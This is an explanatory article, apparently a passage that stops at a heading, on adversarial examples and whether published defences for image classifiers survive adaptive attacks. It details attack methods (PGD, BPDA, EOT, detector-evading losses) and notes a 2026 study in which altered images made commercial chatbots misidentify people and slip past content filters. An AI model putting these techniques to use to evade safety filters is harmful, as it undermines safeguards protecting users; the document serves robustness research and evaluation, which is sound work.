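# Whether defences against adversarial examples survive adaptive and publicly reviewed attacks

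## Adversarial examples, attacks and what it means for a defence to hold

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed a picture of a tabby cat that an image model labelled correctly with 88% confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, the model labelled it "guacamole" with 99% confidence. A defence is a model, or an addition to a model, designed to keep giving right answers despite such changes. Researchers have published many defences, and most of those that experts later attacked have failed.

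The weakness is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks kept by the US standards institute NIST, dates early instances to 1988, in work by Kearns and Li, and to 2004, when other researchers showed that adversarial examples existed for the linear classifiers used in spam filters. Interest grew after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the weakness in deep networks and showed that a change that fools one network can also fool another trained on different data. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to exploit such attacks, after years in which critics had asked, with some justice, who would profit from them. The researchers altered images with a standard attack on freely available vision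 models and showed the results to commercial chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In tests on misidentifying people and slipping past content filters, the images worked between 22% and 100% of the time, and the attacks needed only techniques that were already several years old.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and outputs one label from a fixed list. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. Much of this field's evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in this format, divided into ten classes. A neural network computes a score for every label, turns the scores into probabilities and outputs the most probable label. Its weights, written θ, are the numbers that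 training adjusts.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network gives the true label y a low probability. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight or pixel value increases. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjust the pixels to raise the loss. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini contrasts this with ordinary software, where testers have no gradient to lead them to bugs and have to hunt for them one at a time.

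### Threat models and perturbation budgets

An attacker who may change anything can replace a picture of a cat with a real picture of guacamole, and no defence can or should resist that. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say what would refute the claim.

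The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one label in particular (a targeted attack). Untargeted attacks are easier to carry out, so stopping them is stronger evidence that a defence works.

A perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), usually limits what the attacker may change. It is the largest distance allowed between the original input and the altered one. Two distances are the most common. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to about 3% of the brightness range. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half the brightness range, or every value by about 2.3/255.

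These budgets roughly represent "a change that leaves the picture showing the same thing". Real attackers can rotate an image or put a sticker on a road sign, and Carlini and colleagues concede that bounded changes match real threats poorly. They defend the budgets as a minimum standard, because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under looser and more realistic rules. Such narrow limits also make the problem precise enough to test.

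A white-box attacker knows the whole model and its defence, including the weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them, but may be able to send inputs and read the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call anything in between grey-box. Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider can do to a commercial service. Resistance to white-box attackers implies resistance to black-box attackers, but not the reverse.

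Two scores describe a defended model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Both matter because a stable classifier can still be inaccurate. One that outputs "dog" for every picture never changes its answer, but on CIFAR-10 it is right only one time in ten.

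### Why small changes add up

The simplest classifier computes a single score, w·x + b, where x is the list of the picture's brightness values, w is a list of weights, one for each value, and b is a constant. Suppose it outputs "dog" when the score is above zero and "truck" when it is below. Suppose each of the 3,072 weights is either 0.02 or −0.02, with some of each, and a picture of a dog scores 1. The usual conversion of scores to probabilities gives "dog" a probability of 73%.

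An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 adds a change δ to the picture, which moves the score by w·δ, the sum of each weight times the change to its value. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker moves every value by the full budget, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. The score then falls by

ε × (sum of the absolute weights) = 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.02 ≈ 1.93.

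The picture now scores −0.93, the probability of "dog" drops to 28%, and the label flips. (The sum assumes that no value lies so close to pure black or pure white that the change would take it out of range.)

Random noise of exactly the same size does almost nothing. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, the pushes mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, and its typical size is

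ε × (square root of the sum of the squared weights) = 8/255 × 0.02 × √3,072 ≈ 0.035.

The dog's score stays near 1. Random noise would flip the label only if it caused a deviation nearly 29 times the typical one, so a tester who tried only random noise would almost certainly find no errors and could wrongly report that the model is robust. The ratio between the worst change and the typical one is the square root of the number of values, which is about 55 here and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

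This argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. The worst change within a budget of 0.25 per pixel raised the error to 99%. That budget is large, but possible for images that are nearly all pure black or white. They also tried to harden a neural network by training it on images with random noise added. It still misclassified between 86% and 90% of their adversarial examples, about as many as a network trained without the noise.

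They also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because these networks, too, behave almost linearly. That proposal has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks that consist of many flat pieces joined at creases, and found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, with more creases between them than in a random direction. The linear example therefore explains why thousands of tiny changes can add up and why random testing misses them, but it doesn't fully explain what happens in a deep network. The creases also mean that an attacker has to recompute the best direction along the way, whereas on a linear score that direction is the same everywhere and one step reaches the worst case.

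### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, moving every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argued for a version with many small steps, called projected gradient descent (PGD), which became the standard attack. Under an L-infinity budget, PGD works as follows.

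1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, then check whether the label has changed.

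Steps 2 to 4 make up the update formula

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where xₜ is the image after t steps, ∇ₓ L is the gradient with respect to the pixels and Π is the return to the allowed region. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the general rule for other distances: step in whichever direction of unit size raises the loss fastest. For L2 that means dividing the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and the projection then shrinks a change that is too long back to length ε.

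Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and steps of 2/255, with seven steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change, because the loss inside the budget has many separate peaks and the attack climbs a nearby one. To test how much this matters, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it found were far apart but almost equally high, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. This was a reasonable inference for the networks they had examined, but many later defences had gradients that were far less well behaved.

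### Adversarial training

If PGD can find the images a model gets wrong, training can include them. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change to a given image that produces the highest loss under the current weights. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding weights for which even that highest loss is low. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each image in a batch against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images with their true labels. The trainer has to generate new adversarial examples for each batch because each update changes which examples fool the model. Danskin's theorem supports this procedure. It states that for smooth functions, the slope at the inner maximum is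 a valid direction for lowering the outer objective. The theorem does not strictly apply here, since neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

What a model learns from adversarial training depends on the quality of the attack used to generate its training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on single-step examples and cut the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues trained on single-step examples with larger perturbation budgets, the networks fitted only that narrow kind of change and had no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD examples worked better, but it needed larger networks (small ones output the same class for everything) and reduced clean accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 model had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training, and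 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Later models have improved on these 2017 figures, and Vassilev and colleagues still listed the method in 2025 among the most promising mitigations, alongside mathematical proofs of robustness.

### Why a failed attack proves little

The same CIFAR-10 model scored 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. The model did not change between tests, so the differences in accuracy come from the attacks.

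Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. An image counts towards the true figure only if the model correctly classifies every allowed version of it, but a test checks only the versions that the attack produced. Every truly robust image passes the test, and so does any image whose misclassified versions the attack failed to find.

In ordinary testing, a sample of images may be a little too easy or too hard, but the error shrinks as more images are added. A weak attack underestimates the model's worst-case loss however many images it is run on. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack achieves. A model can score well because it has few adversarial examples or because its obscurity to the attack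 is high, and the score alone does not show which.

Checking every allowed version of an image would show whether a model is robust on it, but there are too many to check. A 32 by 32 image with a budget of 8/255 has up to 17 possible settings for each of its 3,072 values, or about 10 to the power 3,780 versions. For some models, proofs of robustness avoid checking each version and give a lower bound on robust accuracy. For the rest, only stronger attacks can tighten the estimate.

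In *MNIST challenge* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues invited anyone to attack an adversarially trained network that read handwritten digits. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.3. While the weights were secret, the best black-box entry reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. After the weights were released, white-box attacks reduced accuracy further, which gave a tighter upper bound on the network's worst-case accuracy.

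| White-box attack | Date of entry | Accuracy remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 random restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 88.79% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Stopping at the single-step attack would have overstated the network's robustness by more than eight points. After the PGD run with restarts, almost four years of further submissions lowered the measured accuracy by only another 1.62 points. This is about as good as evidence from attacks gets, because many people attacked a fixed target with everything disclosed and made little further progress. The final accuracy is still an upper bound on the network's robustness, since a stronger attack could lower it.

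An attack can also fail because of how it is implemented. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks and scored each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. APGD, a refined form of PGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. The algorithm was nominally the same, and the gap came from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A researcher using the second library would have seen the attack fail and might have credited the defence.

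Combining attacks gives a better estimate of a model's robustness, provided the tester counts an image as broken when any of the attacks breaks it. If one attack fools a model on 40 images in 100 and another fools it on a different 40, testing with either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but the true figure is at most 20%.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Some defences make attacks fail completely without removing the adversarial examples. We can "defend" the dog-and-truck classifier this way by rounding every brightness value to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels before computing the score. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. With a zero gradient, PGD stays where it started and fails.

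Rounding does not remove the weakness. The levels are 17/255 apart, so if the brightness values are evenly spread, a push of 8/255 moves a value to the next level about 8 times in 17. Each crossing changes the rounded value by the full 17/255, so the average change per value is still 8/255 and the score still falls by about 1.93. An attacker who ignores the rounding when computing the gradient, and so pushes each value against its weight, flips the label as easily as before.

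In gradient masking, a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker, but adversarial examples still exist. Rounding, randomness or very long chains of computation can cause it, by design or by accident. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found it in seven of nine defences from one major conference and developed ways round it.

The person who ignored the rounding was carrying out an adaptive attack, one designed to break a particular defence. Athalye and colleagues add that the attack must come after the defence is complete in every detail, and that if the defenders then change something, the attacker gets another turn. Running any number of well-known attacks at their default settings does not qualify, because their inventors tuned them on other models. Reusing an attack that broke an earlier defence is not enough either, and Tramèr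 and colleagues found this habit in many papers whose authors believed they had tested adaptively.

### What holding requires

Carlini's *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* describes a defence as a network that is accurate on the test data and resists adversarial examples. Its designers have to quantify that resistance before anyone can check it. As an example of a complete claim, Athalye and colleagues give 90% accuracy under L-infinity changes of up to 0.031 (roughly 8/255) against an attacker with full white-box access.

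A single attack that stays within 0.031 and leaves accuracy at 60% is enough to refute a claim in that form, even if a hundred others failed. The defender has to show that no such attack exists, which a finite list of failed attacks cannot do. Nearly every dispute in this field stems from that asymmetry. Stating the claim precisely also protects defenders from unfair criticism. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack which exceeds the stated budget, or uses a different distance, has not broken the defence, though it may show that the defence is of little practical use. A modest claim can also hold. If a model is claimed to keep 45% accuracy under attack and does so, the claim is correct, even though the model misclassifies more than half of the test images.

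An evaluation must also assume that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system must stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can work it out by querying the model. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed pattern that the defender always adds to the output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction. Athalye and colleagues also give a defence no credit for making attacks slower, so they count two models as equally robust if one takes a second per image to break and the other takes ten.

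The remaining test of a defence is whether it survives the best attack that anyone finds. In this sense, a defence can only be said to have held so far, and the strength of that evidence depends on who attacked it, how hard they tried and whether they had the code and the weights. Testing by the inventors alone is weak evidence, because the accuracy they report is only an upper bound on accuracy under the best attack, and they have the least reason to look for attacks that would lower it.

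## Expert re-attacks on published defences, 2017 to 2020

In three studies published between 2017 and 2020, small teams of attack specialists tried to break defences that other researchers had published, knowing how those defences worked. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three, so the studies are not independent. The defences came from 29 papers, though, and their authors had tested them with increasing care. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

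### Ten detectors

By 2017 nobody had found a reliable way to label adversarial examples correctly, and some researchers turned to detecting and rejecting them, which looked easier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten schemes from the first seven papers to propose detectors. Three schemes used a second neural network to spot tampering. Three used principal component analysis, which describes data as a mix of patterns ordered by how much they vary. Two used other statistical tests, one blurred the image, and one added randomness to the network. Seven of the ten had no code available, even on request, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them.

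Carlini and Wagner began with an attacker who does not know that a detector exists. Even against this attacker, six of the ten schemes did much worse than their designers believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, which read the inner layers of the classifier, had caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the stronger ones and flagged 28% of untouched pictures.

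Their attack looks for the smallest change that works, where PGD looks for the most damaging change within a budget. It solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's score for label i before it converts scores into probabilities (the logit), and t is the label the attacker wants. The loss ℓ falls until the target's score leads all others by κ, which avoids optimizing for more confidence than the attack needs. A search over c balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed. Carlini and Wagner then measured each defence by the average L2 distance between the original inputs and the adversarial examples the attack found.

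Against a detector the attacker has to do two things at once, and the difficulty lies in writing both into one loss. Suppose the detector outputs a score Z_D(x) that is positive when it considers the input adversarial. Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as one more label beside the N real ones, and gave it the score

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ.

The real labels keep their usual scores. If the detector flags the input, the factor in brackets exceeds 1 and "adversarial" outscores every real label (as long as the top score is positive). If it doesn't, the highest-scoring real label wins. An ordinary attack that makes G output a chosen real label therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. The multiplication keeps all the scores at a similar size. If one part of the loss were thousands of times larger than the other, no value of c would suit both.

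With this loss, every attack on one of the second-network detectors succeeded on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and the average distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Against the detector that read the inner layers, the average distance on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.169 to 0.227, and the changes remained invisible.

Some detectors relied on a quirk of the dataset. One flagged images with unusual weight on the least important principal components, a pattern found in adversarial digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the edges of MNIST images, where the pixels are almost always pure black and a careless attacker leaves them slightly grey. An attacker can avoid changing the border, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. Another detector flagged images whose activations in the network's last hidden layer were untypical of their class. On CIFAR-10,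 80% of the adversarial examples were more typical by this measure than the originals.

The most resistant scheme switched off random neurons, ran the picture through the network many times and measured how much the answers disagreed. The combined function G failed here, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. A less persistent team might have stopped and reported a partly successful defence. Carlini and Wagner found that the disagreement measure used probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no c worked. They replaced the loss with a sum over K copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of neurons switched off:

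ℓ′(x′) = ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′).

If all K copies confidently output the target label, new random draws will almost always output it too, and the disagreement vanishes. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large as usual, with an average distance of 1.1. The attackers called the defence the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

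That exception shows how much the verdict depends on how success is measured. Carlini and Wagner counted a CIFAR-10 defence as evaded if the altered picture looked unchanged to a person. Under a fixed L2 budget of 0.5, an attack that needs an average change of 1.1 would fail on many pictures, and the same defence would show some robust accuracy (though perhaps less against untargeted attacks, which need smaller changes). The evidence against one other scheme is weaker, because its developers had tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while Carlini and Wagner attacked it only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with an attacker unaware of the detector. The selection of defences is a strength of the study, because Carlini and Wagner took the earliest papers as they came and did not pick weak ones.

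### How many of the 2018 defences failed

The second study, by Athalye and colleagues, examined defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Its result is usually cited as "seven of nine". Their slides give 13 defence papers at the conference, nine of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The attacks reduced six of the nine to roughly zero accuracy and partly broke a seventh. The paper lists three defences as out of scope, two because they came with proofs and one because its authors claimed only black-box security. Together with the nine, that makes 12 defences, one fewer than the slides give.

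The failure rate is seven in nine for unproved white-box defences, or six in nine if only complete failures count. Seven in 13 would be misleading because the other four papers were not attacked. In their first abstract, Athalye and colleagues said they had studied all defences accepted to the conference and that seven of eight relied on obfuscated gradients. They later narrowed the description and added a ninth defence, which survived. One of the seven was a statistic for studying adversarial examples, and its authors told the attackers that they had not meant it as a defence. Without it the count is six of eight. Later summaries tend to omit such details. For example, Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the study circumvented all seven, although one of them kept 55% accuracy.

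| Defence | Data and budget | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (the statistic) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, L2 0.005 per pixel | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
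| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, L2 0.005 per pixel | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.015 | 16% |

### Getting the gradient back

Athalye and colleagues gave the name "obfuscated gradients" to gradient masking caused by a defence's design. They used a different technique to overcome each cause.

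Some defences contain a step with no usable slope. Suppose a step p cleans the picture before the classifier f sees it. A computer finds gradients by running the input forwards through every step and then working backwards, multiplying the slopes together. If the slope of p is zero, the whole product is zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the true p forwards, and on the way back puts a smooth substitute q in its place. A cleaning step has to leave pictures recognisable, or the classifier would stop working, so p(x) is usually close to x. The simplest substitute is then q(x) = x, whose slope is 1, and the attacker uses

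∇ₓ L(f(p(x))) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u)), evaluated at u = p(x).

The attack on the rounded dog-and-truck classifier used this form of BPDA, ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker on one defence and failed completely on another.

Other defences make random choices at test time. The attacker knows how the defence makes its choices but cannot predict the next one, and a gradient computed for one random draw r may be of little use against another. Expectation over transformation (EOT) aims at the average loss over all draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

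∇ₓ Eᵣ[ L(fᵣ(x)) ] = Eᵣ[ ∇ₓ L(fᵣ(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f_rᵢ(x)),

where E stands for the average over r, and r₁ to rₙ are fresh draws at each step of the attack.

One ICLR defence enlarged each picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position within a padded frame. When its authors attacked it using a small fixed set of these patterns, accuracy fell to 32.8% on pictures the classifier had originally got right. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". EOT avoids listing every pattern by sampling a few at random at each step to estimate the average over all of them. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

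The last cause is a very long chain of computation, in which gradients shrink to nothing or explode. Defense-GAN runs a long search to replace each input with the nearest picture that an image generator G can produce. Athalye and colleagues avoided working backwards through this search by looking directly for a generator input z whose picture G(z) was close to the original and fooled the classifier. The idea behind Defense-GAN fails because the generator can make such pictures, and a perfect search would return them unchanged. The actual search was imperfect, however, and altered the pictures slightly, which spoiled the attack. Athalye and colleagues then fell back on BPDA and succeeded 45% of the time. The defence held up in the other cases because its search was inaccurate, so this partial success is a poor reason to trust it.

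### Thermometer encoding

Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on the nearly linear behaviour of networks. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), including Goodfellow, tried to break that linearity. Their method replaces each brightness value x with a list of l ones and zeros, where entry k is 1 if x is greater than k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, like the column of a thermometer. The value 0.69 has the same code, and 0.71 has one more 1. As the brightness changes, the code either stays the same or jumps, so PGD has no slope to follow.

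Buckman and colleagues knew that PGD would fail for this reason, so they designed their own attack on the codes and used it for adversarial training, which was more than most designers of defences did in 2018. They reported that the best accuracy under white-box attack on CIFAR-10 had risen from 50.00% to 79.16%.

Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA instead. As the smooth substitute for entry k they took a ramp,

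τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max(x − k/l, 0), 1 ).

For x = 0.66 and ten levels, the ramp gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. Rounding every entry up to a whole number restores the true code. The paper says to round down, apparently by mistake, since that would turn every entry here into 0. The ramp has slope 1 at every level below the pixel's brightness and slope 0 above it, so the substitute gradient for the pixel is the sum of the gradients for the entries that are switched on. This estimate is crude because it omits the next entry up, which would change first if the pixel got brighter, but it was good enough for the attack.

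Without adversarial training, the encoded network kept 50% accuracy under its designers' attack at a perturbation budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 1% at half that budget and 0% at the full budget, no better than a network with no defence. With adversarial training, BPDA reduced the encoded network's accuracy from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training alone keeps nearly 50% accuracy at the same budget, so adding the encoding made the network weaker, because it had learned to resist only the weak attack used to generate its training examples.

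The designers' own results already refuted their claim, though they did not interpret them that way. A black-box attack, using adversarial examples transferred from a different network, had cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. The white-box attack must therefore have missed some adversarial examples.

### A flawed attack on a defence that was broken anyway

Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons in every layer but is more likely to keep strongly active ones. Its designers had tested it with an attack that took a single step along the gradient from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws and reported that their attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

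Dhillon and Carlini (2020) showed in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that this attack had been tested on an incorrect implementation of the defence. The original defence averages its output over many random runs, but Carlini's reconstruction left out the averaging. To bring clean accuracy back to about 83%, he had to draw neurons twice as many times per layer as the designers prescribed. Dhillon and Carlini acknowledge that this discrepancy should have alerted him. The published attack reached its target label less than half the time against the correct version, even after 10,000 steps.

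Dhillon (the defence's lead designer) and Carlini then looked for signs of masking. Adversarial examples made on the same network without pruning fooled the pruned network 70% of the time, more often than the direct attack did. The researchers therefore tried BPDA, running the pruned network forwards but taking the gradient from the unpruned one, and accuracy dropped to 0.1%. The 2018 verdict was right, but for more than two years it had rested on a faulty experiment. Dhillon and Carlini could find the fault only because both teams had released their code. The two also warn that BPDA often weakens an attack because it deliberately follows a wrong gradient, so its failure is not evidence that a defence works.

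### Why adversarial training survived

Athalye and colleagues could not push two defences below their claimed robustness, and both were forms of adversarial training. In the version by Mądry and colleagues, the finished classifier is an ordinary network with usable gradients, because it has no rounding, random choices or long internal search. PGD fools it on about half the test pictures, which is consistent with the robustness its designers claimed. They had also checked for symptoms of gradient masking before publishing. The network had already been trained against a strong attack, and new techniques for recovering lost gradients did not help because its gradients were intact.

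The other surviving defence, cascade adversarial training, survived despite offering little robustness. It kept 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where the networks of Mądry and colleagues keep more than 70%. The original paper had already reported the poor result under a strong attack, so there was no false claim to refute.

Even the better method, adversarial training, had known limits in 2018. It was hard to apply to large photographs, and training against attacks measured by L-infinity distance gave little protection against attacks measured by other distances. Zhang and colleagues describe much the same limits in 2026, though they agree that adversarial training still withstands attacks.

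### Thirteen defences with better tests

After 2018, it became normal for defence papers to include a test against an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues examined whether those tests were any good by re-attacking thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They lowered the accuracy or detection rate of every defence without needing new techniques.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied, but this is not a failure rate for the field because the sample was not representative. They wrote in an early abstract that the defences were "chosen for illustrative and pedagogical purposes". Each had to come from one of the three conferences and illustrate a distinct idea, and where two defences rested on the same idea the team took only one. The sample therefore leaves out more ordinary papers, and nobody knows how those defences would have fared.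 However, the team did not select only for easy targets. They took one defence because it contradicted received wisdom and another because its authors seemed to have done everything right. They also published the results for every defence they had first selected, so they did not drop any that held out.

The study can test how far to trust an inventor's own adaptive attack, but at most ten of its thirteen papers are relevant to that question, because the other three contained no explicit adaptive test. The mistakes in the ten varied, as the three cases below show. Twelve of the thirteen author teams confirmed that the study's attacks worked, and the remaining one did not reply.

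### k-winners-take-all

Most gradient masking is accidental, but Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) proposed it openly in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, with a network component designed to invalidate the gradient. Each layer passes on its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer outputs 0.90, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.10, and k is 2. The layer passes on 0.90 and 0.52. If a tiny change to the picture raises the 0.51 to 0.53, the third neuron replaces the second, and the next layer receives quite different input. Across thousands of neurons, these switches divide the loss into many small regions with sudden jumps between them. A gradient measured in one region describes only that region and doesn't show where the jumps are.

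Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss jump about without rising. It found adversarial examples apparently by luck. They then smoothed the loss by averaging its slope over M = 20,000 random points around the picture, in pairs on opposite sides:

g(x) ∝ Σⱼ [ ∇ₓ L(θ, x + δⱼ, y) + ∇ₓ L(θ, x − δⱼ, y) ], with the sum over M/2 random changes δⱼ of typical size 8/255.

This resembles EOT, except that the attacker supplies the randomness. Averaging over so many points smooths out the individual cliffs and leaves the general trend. After 100 steps along this averaged slope, the accuracy of the adversarially trained version on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. The same type of network keeps more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding the new component removed the protection that adversarial training had provided.

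Xiao and colleagues had run PGD for only 20 to 40 steps without restarts, which is little for such a rough surface. Since they expected gradients to fail, their more important test was a black-box attack. They trained a separate copy of the network, made adversarial examples on it and tried them on the original. They considered this the strongest black-box attack available. But networks trained from different starting points can differ greatly inside, and Tramèr and colleagues say even the best such transfers usually succeed less than half the time, so this test could hardly refute a claim of 50% accuracy. Attacks that query the original network would have been a fairer test, but Xiao and colleagues did not run any.

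### A detector that listens for noise

*The Odds Are Odd*, a 2019 detector, rests on the observation that adversarial examples tolerate random noise badly. Let y be the label the network outputs, i any other label, z the list of scores and η random noise. For each rival label the detector computes

Δ̄ᵢ = E_η[ z(x + η)ᵢ − z(x + η)ᵧ ] + [ z(x)ᵧ − z(x)ᵢ ].

The first term grows when noise makes the network favour the rival label more. The second measures how confident the network is without noise. The two roughly cancel for an ordinary picture. A large total means that the network is confident about the picture without noise but becomes less so once noise is added. The detector rejects the input if any total passes a threshold. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

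The designers had tried an adaptive attack, PGD with EOT over the noise, and it mostly failed. Tramèr and colleagues use the two terms to explain why. Plain PGD maximises the loss, which produces abnormal confidence and inflates the second term. Attacks that seek the smallest change stop just across the border between two labels, where noise easily pushes the picture back, and this inflates the first term. Adding EOT to PGD makes the picture stable under noise, but it changes only how the gradient is computed. The attack still maximises the loss, so the abnormal confidence remains and the defence can detect it.

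The re-attack changes the goal. It picks an untouched picture xₜ from another class and looks for an x′ within the budget that minimises

‖ z(x′) − z(xₜ) ‖².

The altered picture then gets nearly the same scores as a real member of the other class, with normal confidence. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the attempts. A more computationally intensive version of the detector, with ten kinds of noise, caught only 10%, because a detector that runs more tests has to relax each threshold to avoid more false alarms. When EOT was applied to the new goal, the detection rate was 0%, below the rate of false alarms on untouched pictures. Another team independently published a very similar attack. Tramèr and colleagues expect the attack to work less well on an adversarially trained classifier, whose scores are harder to control, but they left that combination as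 an open question.

### An ensemble and an unfinished attack

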